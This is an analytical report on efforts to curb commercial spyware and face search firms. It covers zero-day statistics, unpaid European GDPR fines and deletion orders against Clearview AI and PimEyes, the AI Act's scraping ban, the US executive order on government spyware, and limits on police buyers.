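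Warning targets makes it harder for a spyware vendor to keep its exploits secret. In December 2025, Google warned several hundred targets of Intellexa's customers, giving them a chance to replace their phones or have researchers examine the devices. If researchers find the exploit, the phone maker can fix the flaw for everyone. Companies also share leads. A tip from Meta led Google to malicious image files that attacked Samsung phones.

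There is little public evidence about what replacement exploits cost. In 2019, Crowdfense, which buys exploits to resell to governments, advertised up to $3 million for an iPhone attack. In 2024, it advertised $5 million to $7 million. These are offers, not recorded sales, and growing demand could have raised them as much as better phone security did. But the top 2024 offer equals what one European customer paid NSO in 2019, so a single fix may destroy an exploit worth as much as a whole contract.

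A vendor can spread that loss across its customers. A $7 million exploit costs $175,000 per customer with 40 customers and $700,000 with ten. Sanctions and scandals that drive customers away should therefore make each fix harder for the vendor to absorb, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Google's yearly zero-day counts

Google's analysts counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. Spyware vendors and their customers accounted for 18, traditional state espionage groups for 15 and financially motivated criminals for nine, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026) and the analysts' own report. These figures include likely cases. Counting only firm attributions, vendors still led state groups by 15 to 12, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*.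 State groups had led in 2024, when Google linked five zero-days each to Chinese and North Korean state groups and, in its report at the time, eight to vendors.

Vendors' lead of three over state groups is small given that 48 zero-days have no known user. If state groups used four more of those than vendors did, the order would reverse. The change since 2024 is also partly due to North Korea, to which Google attributed no zero-days in 2025.

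The totals also include many zero-days unrelated to spying on individuals. Almost half of the 2025 zero-days (43) were in business software and equipment such as corporate firewalls, which state groups favour as targets. Spyware vendors mostly target phones and browsers. Zero-days in phone operating systems fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025, which looks like a failure of phone security after one good year.

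But better security can push this number up. Suppose attackers carry out ten attacks in one year, each using one flaw, and five the next year, each needing three. The count rises from 10 to 15 while the number of attacks halves. Google's analysts think longer chains of flaws inflated the 2025 figure. They also recovered more complete chains that year, whereas earlier they had sometimes found only one of several flaws.

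The counts are an even poorer guide to harm. NSO used a single flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to reach about 1,400 phones, while another flaw might be used to spy on one minister. Google's count also leaves out attacks that use an already fixed flaw against an outdated phone, and it can miss vendors that are better at hiding. But the 2025 figures show that vendors could still obtain new exploits, years after the first blacklisting and after the sanctions on Intellexa.

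### How durable hardening is

Hardening is arguably the most durable control, because a fix stays in place without an official to enforce it. The Treasury took three people off its Intellexa sanctions list within two years, whereas a change of government cannot reopen the flaw NSO used in 2019. Fixes also work against vendors beyond the reach of Western courts and against the government customers that the WhatsApp injunction does not cover.

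Vendors keep finding new routes, which is evidence against it. Google's total has stayed between 60 and 100 a year since 2021, above the earlier level. The methods its analysts examined in 2025 for escaping a browser's sandbox all went through the operating system or the phone's graphics hardware, rather than attacking the sandbox's general design.

The attack on Samsung phones avoided most of the newer defences. The malicious images apparently arrived over WhatsApp, and the target probably had to tap one to download it. A Samsung service that automatically scans saved pictures then opened the file, using image-reading code that lacked several standard protections. A single flaw gave the attacker access to every photo and video on the phone. Hardening a messaging app does little good if another program on the phone will open the file.

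The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different things. Each fix lasts, but there are always more flaws to find and fix. Unlike a sanctions office, companies do this as part of their ordinary business, and one update to WhatsApp protects more than 3 billion users. The effect of the booter takedowns wore off because customers could find another site within days, whereas a spyware vendor that loses an exploit has to spend months or millions replacing it.

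Security fixes may also reduce how many people a vendor can attack. In 2019 NSO reached 1,400 phones within weeks, without the targets having to do anything. The attempts WhatsApp described in 2026 required a click and went to fewer than ten people. This is weak evidence, since WhatsApp sees only what crosses its own service, NSO had lost customers in the meantime, and the court did not accept that WhatsApp had proved NSO was responsible for the 2026 attempts.

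Publishing a fix also puts people who don't install it at greater risk, because other attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation by several groups is shrinking, so delaying an update is more dangerous than it used to be.

They also expected AI to help attackers find flaws and write exploits faster in 2026, and to help defenders find and fix flaws before anyone uses them. If AI speeds up the search for flaws, a vendor could replace a lost exploit more easily, but each exploit might also stop working sooner. Phone makers have an advantage because one update can fix a flaw for everyone whose phone receives it.

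## Fines, deletion orders and bans against face search firms

People can't change their faces, so once a firm has copied someone's photos and turned the face into a searchable record, that person depends on the firm to delete it or on someone with the power to force the firm to. In Europe, data protection regulators formally have that power. Between 2022 and 2024, five of them fined Clearview AI a little over €100 million in total. By April 2025 the company had paid none of it, and its database was about twenty times as large as in 2020.

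### How European law covers a firm abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018, governs almost anything a firm does with personal data, including collecting and storing it. The firm needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Biometric data, which includes the vectors that face search software computes, gets extra protection. Britain kept nearly the same text after it left the EU.

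A firm with no office in the EU still falls under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Clearview doesn't sell to the people in its photos, so regulators relied on the monitoring condition.

Clearview arguably monitors people, because a single search can bring together pictures of one person from different years and places, with links to the pages where they appeared. That is roughly what a private detective would be hired to compile. The point isn't obvious, since the company copies public pages, as a search engine does, and does not follow any particular person around the web.

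The Upper Tribunal, the British appeal court that ruled on Clearview in October 2025, interpreted "monitoring" broadly. It held that a machine can monitor people by collecting, sorting and storing data that somebody may later use to build a profile, even if no human is watching. The regulation also covers a firm whose work is "related to" monitoring by its customers. On that reading, almost any firm that indexes faces from the web is subject to European law, wherever its office is.

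Regulators largely agreed that Clearview had broken the rules. On 27 May 2021 the London campaign group Privacy International and its allies complained to the authorities of five countries, and all five found the practice unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. The Dutch authority, which ran its own investigation, held that the company's business interest was not a legitimate interest. It added that biometric data were central to the service and that the people affected included children, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

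The regulation also requires foreign firms it covers to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Clearview never appointed one, and the Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities each counted that as a further violation.

### Fines that nobody could collect

Italy's regulator was the first to fine Clearview, and the accompanying order was typical of later ones. It banned the company from collecting more images of people in Italy and required it to erase those it had (European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, which brings the national authorities together, *Facial recognition*, 2022). The Greek case began with one person's request to see their own data, which Clearview had not satisfied (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022).

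In December 2021, France's data protection authority gave Clearview two months to stop using people's data and delete it, and the company did not reply. In October 2022 the authority fined it €20 million and set a new two-month deadline, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, as SecurityWeek reported. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, so the authority added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the penalty, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million for several violations together, according to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview lost its right to appeal that fine because it did not object in time, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

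| Country | Decision | Sum | Order | Paid by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint an EU representative | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop processing UK residents' data and delete them | Nothing; a tribunal had quashed the fine |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, answer the complainant's request | Nothing |
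| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete within two months | Nothing |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | No new order; penalty for missing the October deadline | Nothing |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with up to €5.1 million more for disobeying | Nothing |

Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom and Italy's IrpiMedia, documents Clearview's non-payment and shows where the collection process stopped. When a Greek company ignores a fine, the regulator passes the debt to the tax authority, which can pursue the company's money and property. Clearview has neither in Greece, and the tax authority can't recover the sum abroad without an agreement between Greece and the United States.

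Greece failed to deliver its decision to Clearview. Its foreign ministry sent the papers to the consulate in New York, where the company lists its address, but a consular note of September 2024 records that no representative came to receive them. Italy sent its notice by the same route and got no reply. The Italian state's lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm.

Fines against foreign firms are hard to collect because courts in most countries, including the United States, don't enforce another state's penalties unless a treaty requires it. A 2021 study for the EDPB warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad for this reason. American courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties, so damages that a European wins in a European court might be easier to collect than a fine, though nobody seems to have tried this against Clearview. Google, Amazon and Meta pay GDPR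 fines because they have offices, staff and revenue in the EU.

The Greek regulator considered a reprimand but instead imposed the largest fine it could, as a signal. "We don't expect to get the payment," one official told Solomon.

The unpaid fines may still help keep Clearview out of Europe, though they give it no reason to delete anything. They total six or seven times the company's recurring revenue, which was about $16 million a year in early 2025. If Clearview opened a European office or billed a European police force, a tax authority would have something to seize. To sell there, the company would first have to settle debts larger than it could probably hope to earn in Europe.

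### The British appeal

The British penalty has gone furthest in the courts because Clearview contested it instead of ignoring it. The Information Commissioner's Office proposed a fine of just over £17 million in November 2021 and imposed less than half that amount in May 2022. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal quashed the fine on 17 October 2023.

The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain, since its customers used the service for that purpose. But those customers were foreign governments' police and security agencies. The GDPR doesn't apply to what foreign governments do, and the tribunal concluded that Clearview's work for them was also exempt, as Slaughter and May's *The First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains.

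The Upper Tribunal reversed that on 6 October 2025. It held that the exemption covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and that a private company does not qualify just because its customers are states. The lower tribunal had never explained why Clearview's own processing, as distinct from its customers', should be exempt, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI*. The judges sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal, but in December they gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal first, as the ICO notes.

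That court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The appeal concerns how far the regulation reaches abroad. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, written for the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel to both sides, expected it to interest many data protection lawyers. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator. Clearview says that it does not itself monitor anyone, that its processing does not "relate to" its customers' monitoring, and that services to foreign states are exempt. To win the appeal, it must succeed on the first ground, because it claims no exemption for monitoring of its own, and on either the second or the third.

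The first point looks like the hardest for Clearview, given how widely the Upper Tribunal defined monitoring. But the judges may want a narrower rule, because if storing data that someone might later use for profiling counts as monitoring, British law would also reach many foreign data brokers and perhaps some search engines.

The court had published no judgment by early December 2026. If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was the right size. No British tribunal has considered either question, more than four years after the penalty. If the regulator won there too, it would face the same problem as Greece, with a valid claim against a company in New York.

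### What a deletion order requires

Each order covers people in one country, and Clearview says it cannot tell which people those are. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company cannot delete French residents' data because a public photo does not show whether someone has French citizenship. At the Court of Appeal, Clearview argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

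Face search firms could remove a large share of one country's photos without deleting everything, by filtering on web address, language and location data. The regulators asked about where people are, not about citizenship, and the page a photo comes from often gives a good indication. A picture on the website of a football club in Lyon probably shows someone in France. Filtering would still miss many people and wrongly remove some others. If complying with one country's order did require deleting everything, the orders would be far more severe than the fines.

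In December 2021 the privacy commissioner of British Columbia ordered Clearview to stop offering its service in the province and to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of people there without their consent and to delete those it had. Clearview, which had already left the Canadian market, argued that the province had no authority over it and that it could not comply. The second claim was hard to sustain, because Clearview had told an Illinois court in 2020 that it was screening out photos whose location data or web addresses pointed to that state. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2024, and Clearview appealed.

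Deleting one named person's data is much easier, because that person can supply a photo and the firm can search for matches. Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, found his biometric profile in Clearview's system and complained to the regulator in Hamburg. After an 11-month investigation, the regulator ordered Clearview to delete the profile and confirm the deletion, according to Biometric Update's *Delete one person’s biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI*. Clearview told the regulator that it had deleted certain data.

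Even that kind of deletion won't last unless the firm keeps some record of the face to reject the same photos when its crawler finds them again. A person who wants to stay out of the index may therefore have to let the firm keep their vector. Outsiders also can't check whether a deletion happened. Marx learned about his profile because he asked for his data and got an answer, but when Solomon sent a request on behalf of one of its reporters, Clearview did not reply.

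### Directors and the American class action

Because Clearview is out of reach, some Europeans are pursuing the people who run it. On 28 October 2025 noyb, a digital rights group in Vienna led by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint against the company (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Austria's regulator had found Clearview's practice illegal in 2023 but had not fined the company. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and under section 63 of Austria's data protection act, managers can face prison, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

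The Dutch regulator has been investigating since 2024 whether it can fine Clearview's directors personally. It considers directors liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it and choose not to, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Six decisions in five countries would make it difficult for a director to claim not to have known about the violations.

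An Austrian conviction would mostly restrict where Clearview's managers could travel, because extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and scraping public photos is generally not a crime in the United States. The Austrian case has victims, as the Greek Predator case did, but Clearview has no office in Austria, and prosecutors would first have to take up the complaint.

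American courts can enforce money judgments against Clearview. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue for fixed sums, and a large class of people sued over the photos in the company's database. Clearview could not have paid anything close to the damages they could claim, so in 2024 the two sides agreed that the class would receive a 23 percent stake in the company instead of cash. The stake was worth an estimated $51.75 million, which valued Clearview at about $225 million.

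The settlement did not require Clearview to close its database. It also gave the people whose faces were in the database a financial reason to hope the company would keep the photos and sell more searches, since they would profit if it prospered.

A federal appeals court threw out Clearview AI's privacy settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that people outside the states with strong privacy laws would have received comparatively "meager" benefits, and that the judges held that someone representing the nationwide group should have agreed to those terms before a judge approved them. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the court also saw the deal as largely a way to give the lawyers a chance at a large payment later. So Clearview has not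 paid its American claimants under that deal either, but their claim survives, and a creditor in the United States can collect.

### A larger database and a smaller market

Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion images in early 2020. The figure was over 20 billion when Greece fined the company in July 2022, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. It was more than 30 billion in the Dutch decision, and by 2025 the company advertised over 60 billion.

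These are the company's own numbers, and it has an incentive to overstate them. If they are accurate, Clearview added about 7 billion images a year before the Greek fine and about 13 billion a year afterwards. It might have grown faster without intervention, but the totals show no sign that any regulator slowed it down. The number of people in the index has surely grown much less than the number of images, since 60 billion photos must include many of the same faces. The extra photos still make people already in the index easier to match, because they show them at different ages and angles.

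Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there apparently need a VPN to reach its tool. The Dutch regulator told organisations in the Netherlands that using the service is illegal and that they risk heavy fines. The regulator can enforce the threat because Dutch police forces and companies have budgets and offices in the country.

The fines and orders are meant to keep the product out of the European market and to protect the people photographed, and only the first seems to have happened. The French police probably won't run a Lyon woman's picture through Clearview now, but a police department in Texas still can, as can any other foreign agency that Clearview accepts as a customer, using photos she never agreed to give.

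Exclusion protects people more than this suggests. Most people have much more to fear from their own country's police than from foreign police, so cutting off local customers probably prevents most of the searches that could have led to a European's arrest. The benefit is smallest for people who cross borders, such as migrants, asylum seekers and activists in exile. American immigration officers are among Clearview's main customers, and someone refused entry at an airport would have little way of learning that a face search had contributed.

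It is uncertain how much of the exclusion the fines caused. Clearview had left Canada before any regulator there issued a binding order, and European police forces that had tried the service came under pressure from their own regulators and newspapers before the first fine. Clearview says it has no European customers, which also supports its legal argument that European law doesn't apply to it. Nobody outside the company has audited this claim, and no one has publicly shown it to be false.

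### PimEyes

PimEyes should have been an easier case for regulators than Clearview, because it sells to anyone while Clearview chooses its customers. It offers people in Germany a subscription priced in euros, so the GDPR covers it as a company offering a service to people in the EU, and no court needs to define monitoring. Yet none of the fines above were against PimEyes, and the German authority that took up a complaint against it closed the case without ordering anything.

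Marx filed that complaint too, in July 2020, with the same Hamburg regulator. PimEyes began in Poland and, while the case was open, claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize in turn. It now appears to be in Dubai, and its owner is Georgian. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the Hamburg authority apparently never checked whether any of these addresses was accurate.

The moves mattered because enforcement under the GDPR depends on where a firm has its offices. If its main European office is in one member state, that state's regulator leads. If it has no office in the EU, each authority can act on its own but has no assets to seize. A case log published by noyb shows that neither arrangement worked for PimEyes. In August 2022 Hamburg's regulator said that it could not enforce a decision, and that Poland was not responsible either unless someone proved that PimEyes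 still had an office there. In October 2023 noyb sent Hamburg information from the Polish company register about an address that PimEyes had used, where other companies were still registered.

The Hamburg authority closed the case in November 2025. It considered PimEyes's conduct unlawful but decided it only had to send the company an information letter, because PimEyes was in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. On 30 April 2026 Marx sued the authority in a case brought by noyb and supported by the Chaos Computer Club, which announced the suit on its website in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026).

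The Hamburg regulator has a practical argument for not pursuing PimEyes. It has limited staff, and after the Clearview fines it could reasonably predict that a decision would go unenforced. But PimEyes, unlike Clearview, takes payments from the European public, which weakens that prediction. The remedies that noyb suggests depend on this difference. The authority could freeze the company's funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against the managing director personally. If PimEyes uses a European bank or host, one of those orders could cost it real money. An investigation would at least establish whether it does, but Hamburg does not seem to have looked.

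PimEyes also says that it breaks no rules. It told IrpiMedia that it does not process biometric data, and that it compares images by "photo indexing" and finds public websites with similar content. This is hard to reconcile with its ability to find the same person in different clothes, in a different place and years apart. An ordinary image search can find copies of a photo without measuring the face, but finding other photos of the same person requires some representation of the face. The company says that it also verifies email addresses, tries to detect searches for children and watches for misuse.

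### The AI Act's ban on untargeted face scraping

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned building or expanding face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban seems to fit PimEyes and Clearview exactly. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For almost 18 months, nobody in Germany was responsible for enforcing the ban in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026), but the German cabinet did not adopt a draft law until February 2026. The law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency responsible for enforcement and for handling complaints under the Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

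By mid-October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not tell Koever whether it had opened an investigation. It can investigate without a complaint. It could demand information and documents from the company and start by determining whether PimEyes falls under the ban. Koever thinks PimEyes very likely does, because of how the site builds its index.

Two and a half months is a short time for a new authority, and its silence isn't evidence that it is doing nothing. The German state also has conflicting interests. In 2024 the governing parties proposed letting the federal police compare faces with publicly available images, after journalists using a face search tool helped trace a fugitive accused of terrorism who had been in hiding for decades. Critics including the Chaos Computer Club say years of inaction against illegal face search sites have made the technique look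 normal enough for the government to copy.

The new ban removes most of the room for legal argument, although a fine of €35 million is no easier to collect in Dubai than one of €20 million. Under the GDPR a regulator has to weigh interests, identify the people affected and, for a foreign firm, show a connection with its territory, whereas under the AI Act it mainly has to show how the company built its database. That should help when an authority asks a bank, a web host or a search engine to stop serving the site, because the intermediary can see that the product itself is illegal.

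### The software and the index

Blocking PimEyes would leave its rivals available. IrpiMedia tested several other public sites that matched faces with mugshots, sex offender registers and old news stories. Some could also be reached through the anonymity network Tor. Many such services have anonymous operators, take cryptocurrency and use web hosts in places like Belize. How quickly new ones could appear depends on which parts of face search are hard to reproduce.

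Researchers have published face recognition models that anyone can download, and a programmer could use one to build a small search tool in a few days. Banning these models would be difficult for the same reason as banning any other open-weight model.

However, good software matters more as the index grows. The expected number of false matches per search is roughly the number of images multiplied by the rate at which the software confuses two strangers. Suppose a free model confuses one pair of strangers in a million. With 50,000 photos, it would produce a false match about once in 20 searches. With 60 billion, it would produce about 60,000 per search, and the right person would be hard to pick out. Software a thousand times more accurate would still produce about 60. So a hobbyist can search one town or one university, but searching the whole web requires better software as well as more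 photos.

The index takes much longer to reproduce. A crawler that copied 1,000 suitable photos a second would need almost two years to collect 60 billion. One ten times faster would need about ten weeks, which a well-funded firm could manage if websites allowed it, but large social networks try to block crawlers and put much of their content behind a login. An established firm also holds photos that their owners have since deleted, which a newcomer can't collect.

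The barrier to building a face index isn't very high. PimEyes is a small company and has indexed billions of faces, and Clearview had 3 billion images while it was still a little-known start-up. An index can also be stolen. A typical face vector has 512 numbers and takes up about 2 kilobytes, so 60 billion of them would fill roughly 120 terabytes, or six large hard disks, plus some more for the web addresses that lead to names. That is too much for a memory stick, but a hacker or an insider with a few weeks of access might copy it, and no deletion order would reach the copies.

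Deletion orders target the right thing, because face search software can't find anyone without an index of faces. But they work only while few parties hold the index and a regulator can enforce an order against at least one of them. American authorities can do this with Clearview, but the European authorities that ordered it to delete data cannot. Nobody has publicly established where the PimEyes index is.

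Deletion orders and the AI Act's ban do little about small collections of photos. The ban covers untargeted scraping, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who downloads one company's staff photos to identify one employee, and no regulator would notice anyway. A few thousand photos may be enough for a stalker who already knows where a stranger works or studies. The large public index matters most when the user has only a face to go on, as with the photo taken on a train.

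The ban may do more to deter new face search firms than to stop PimEyes. A founder in Wrocław or Munich who wanted to build a face index today would know from the start that the product is illegal, and authorities could reach the firm's office and bank account. The founder could still set up in Dubai, as PimEyes apparently has, but would have to run the firm from abroad and find hosts and payment companies willing to serve it. Some would do so, and nobody has counted how many have given up.

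## Limits on the buyers: police, border and intelligence agencies

European regulators can stop a police force in Stockholm or Rotterdam from searching Clearview's database because the force is under their jurisdiction, although they have not made the company delete the database. Such customers are also few. NSO Group told a European Parliament inquiry in 2022 that its active customers in the EU were 22 agencies in 12 countries. A rule that binds those agencies still applies if they switch to one of NSO's competitors, and nobody has to trace the vendors' shell companies to enforce it.

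These agencies are hard to constrain because they belong to the state that writes the rules. A minister who wants spyware sits in the same cabinet as the minister who would have to forbid it, and both can keep the purchase secret. A national rule also leaves every other government free to buy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 100 countries have spyware or similar hacking tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

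### The American executive order of 2023

In March 2023 President Biden limited the spyware that federal agencies could use, after foreign governments had turned such tools on American officials. Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), an agency may not make operational use of commercial spyware if it determines, from credible information, that the product poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the US government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. Agencies have to look for facts such as these:

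- A foreign government has used the spyware to break into American government computers or employees' devices.
- The vendor keeps or passes on customers' data without permission, or a foreign state that spies on the United States controls it.
- A foreign customer has used any of the vendor's products to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents, or to track Americans without legal authority.
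- The vendor sells to governments that the State Department's yearly human rights reports link to systematic political repression.

Nearly all of this concerns what the vendor and its other customers do. The Constitution and the wiretap laws still determine whom an American agency may hack. An agency that broke into a protester's phone with a tool from a vendor with a clean record might violate those laws without violating the order.

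Agencies may still use any spyware for testing, research, cybersecurity and developing countermeasures, or to investigate crimes involving the spyware's sale or use. A few senior officials can also waive the ban for up to a year in "extraordinary circumstances" if no feasible alternative exists, but they must tell the president within 72 hours.

Other purchases fall outside the order. *Spy Games* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the order does not cover spyware the government makes itself or mention state and local police. It covers only "end-to-end" products, so a single exploit bought from a broker seems to fall outside it. It also covers only remote access, so it does not restrict tools that extract data from phones and other devices when officers have the device in their hands. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026)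 reports that in September 2026 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) set aside $96 million over five years for such tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite.

Before an agency uses a spyware product, one of six officials, such as the attorney general or the secretary of homeland security, must certify that it does not pose the risks the order forbids. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and normally wait seven days. Its reports go to the White House, not to the public. The order sets no penalty for violations, and any president can revoke it.

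### ICE's contract with Paragon

The best-documented test of the executive order began in September 2024, when ICE signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions. Paragon, founded by Israelis, makes Graphite, spyware that can take over a phone without the user clicking anything and read its encrypted messages. In October the Biden administration issued a stop-work order while it checked whether the deal complied with the executive order. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, under President Trump, although the executive order had not changed, and closed it out on 20 January 2026. The review held up the contract for about ten of its sixteen months, which is the clearest case of the executive order delaying a purchase.

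During the pause, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon, and WhatsApp disclosed that Paragon's customers had used Graphite against about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. Under the order, spying on journalists to intimidate them is one factor that counts against a vendor. But agencies must also consider whether the vendor has tried to remove the risk, for example by cancelling contracts. Paragon says it stopped supplying Italy's intelligence agencies after they declined its help in finding out whether they had used Graphite against a journalist. An official could approve Graphite in good faith on that basis. The weakness of this process is that the official works for the department that wants the tool.

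In a letter to Congress dated 1 April 2026, ICE (2026) acknowledged using spyware. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that he had approved a "specific tool", which he did not name, and had certified that it met the order's conditions. But the order assigns that certification to the secretary of homeland security, who may not delegate it. The secretary may have signed a separate certification, though Lyons did not mention one.

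In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party. ICE may have dropped Graphite, or it may get the software from a reseller whose contract doesn't name Paragon. The order also covers indirect use, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

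Congress has had little luck getting answers from ICE. In a July letter to the agency, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the department, wrote that committee staff had been asking for a briefing since December without a substantive answer (HSGAC, 2026). Journalists learned slightly more by suing. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE identified 673 pages that might be relevant and at first released 77, most of them heavily redacted. In one of the released pages, Paragon promised that its security team would minimise the risk of "exposure and attribution" for customers.

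The order may have influenced vendors more than it influenced ICE. A vendor that wants American customers now has a reason to drop abusive ones elsewhere. Paragon told ICE that it sold only to governments that had passed checks on democracy and human rights, and it cut off Italy in early 2025, while its American contract was frozen. Paragon also had its reputation to protect, so the timing is weak evidence that the order caused the cutoff, but a limit on one large buyer could protect people in other countries in this way. The effect depends on vendors believing that the limit is real. NSO now tells an American court that it is "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency will use Pegasus.

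### The Pall Mall code and the European Parliament

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies and campaigners to discuss the trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed its code of practice for states. They pledged to use such tools only where lawful and necessary, to put that use under independent oversight, to control exports and to consider barring irresponsible vendors from public contracts. The code is voluntary, and nobody checks whether governments follow it. Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, which had all had spyware scandals, endorsed it, but Israel, where many of the vendors are based, did not.

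A shared code could still be useful, for example if its supporters agreed to buy only from vendors that met common conditions. They have not agreed to this, and there is no public sign that the code has stopped a purchase. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, urges states to work towards a binding, enforceable framework.

The European Parliament had asked for stronger rules two years before the code. Its inquiry into Pegasus ended in June 2023 with recommendations that member states notify people they had spied on, guarantee them a remedy and let independent bodies see the data. It also recommended a fund for victims' legal costs and a laboratory to examine their phones. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the inquiry, told Rijtano in November 2026 that "nothing has been done", which is slightly too harsh because a separate EU law on media freedom, in force since August 2025, restricts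 the use of spyware against journalists. But the recommendations remain unimplemented, and the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so governments can refuse to cooperate on those grounds, as they did during the inquiry.

Poland shows how much the limits on buyers depend on who is in office. Its anti-corruption bureau used Pegasus to take some 85,000 messages from Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign, and state television broadcast altered versions. After the government changed in December 2023, the new prosecutor general told parliament that the services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Outside researchers have never come close to such a precise count for any country. Buyers keep records of their targets, which a new government can read if it chooses to.

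### European police and Clearview

Clearview first spread through free trials for individual officers, often without their superiors' knowledge. By February 2020, people at 88 public agencies in 24 countries outside the United States had tried it, according to company data that BuzzFeed News obtained.

Some employees of Sweden's police used Clearview's service without authorisation between the autumn of 2019 and March 2020. In February 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the force 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered the police to train their staff, to tell the people whose photos they had uploaded, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and to try to have Clearview erase those photos. The fine was about one four-hundredth of the total that regulators have imposed on Clearview itself, but the Swedish authority could make the police pay it.

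The fine can't have stopped the Swedish searches, which had ended nearly a year earlier, but it may have discouraged later use. European forces have not openly returned to Clearview, and the Dutch regulator's 2024 warning to users made returning riskier, though secret use by an intelligence service would be hard to find. Officers who had only tested a free app also gave up little by stopping. A force that had built its investigations around face search for five years would probably have resisted more.

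### The Illinois settlement and federal purchases

Clearview lost its private customers in a similar way. Its clients in early 2020 included shops, banks and other companies. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law on behalf of groups such as survivors of domestic violence, who feared that abusers could use the tool to find them. In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed to stop offering trial accounts to police officers without their employers' approval, and not to sell to Illinois's state and local agencies, including the police, for five years, until May 2027.

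This settlement is separate from the one with the class of people in the database, which an appeals court threw out in 2026. Clearview had already told the court in 2020 that it would cancel its private accounts, so this settlement mainly made that promise permanent and enforceable. Private individuals can no longer hope to get access to Clearview through a friend in corporate security, but they can subscribe to PimEyes.

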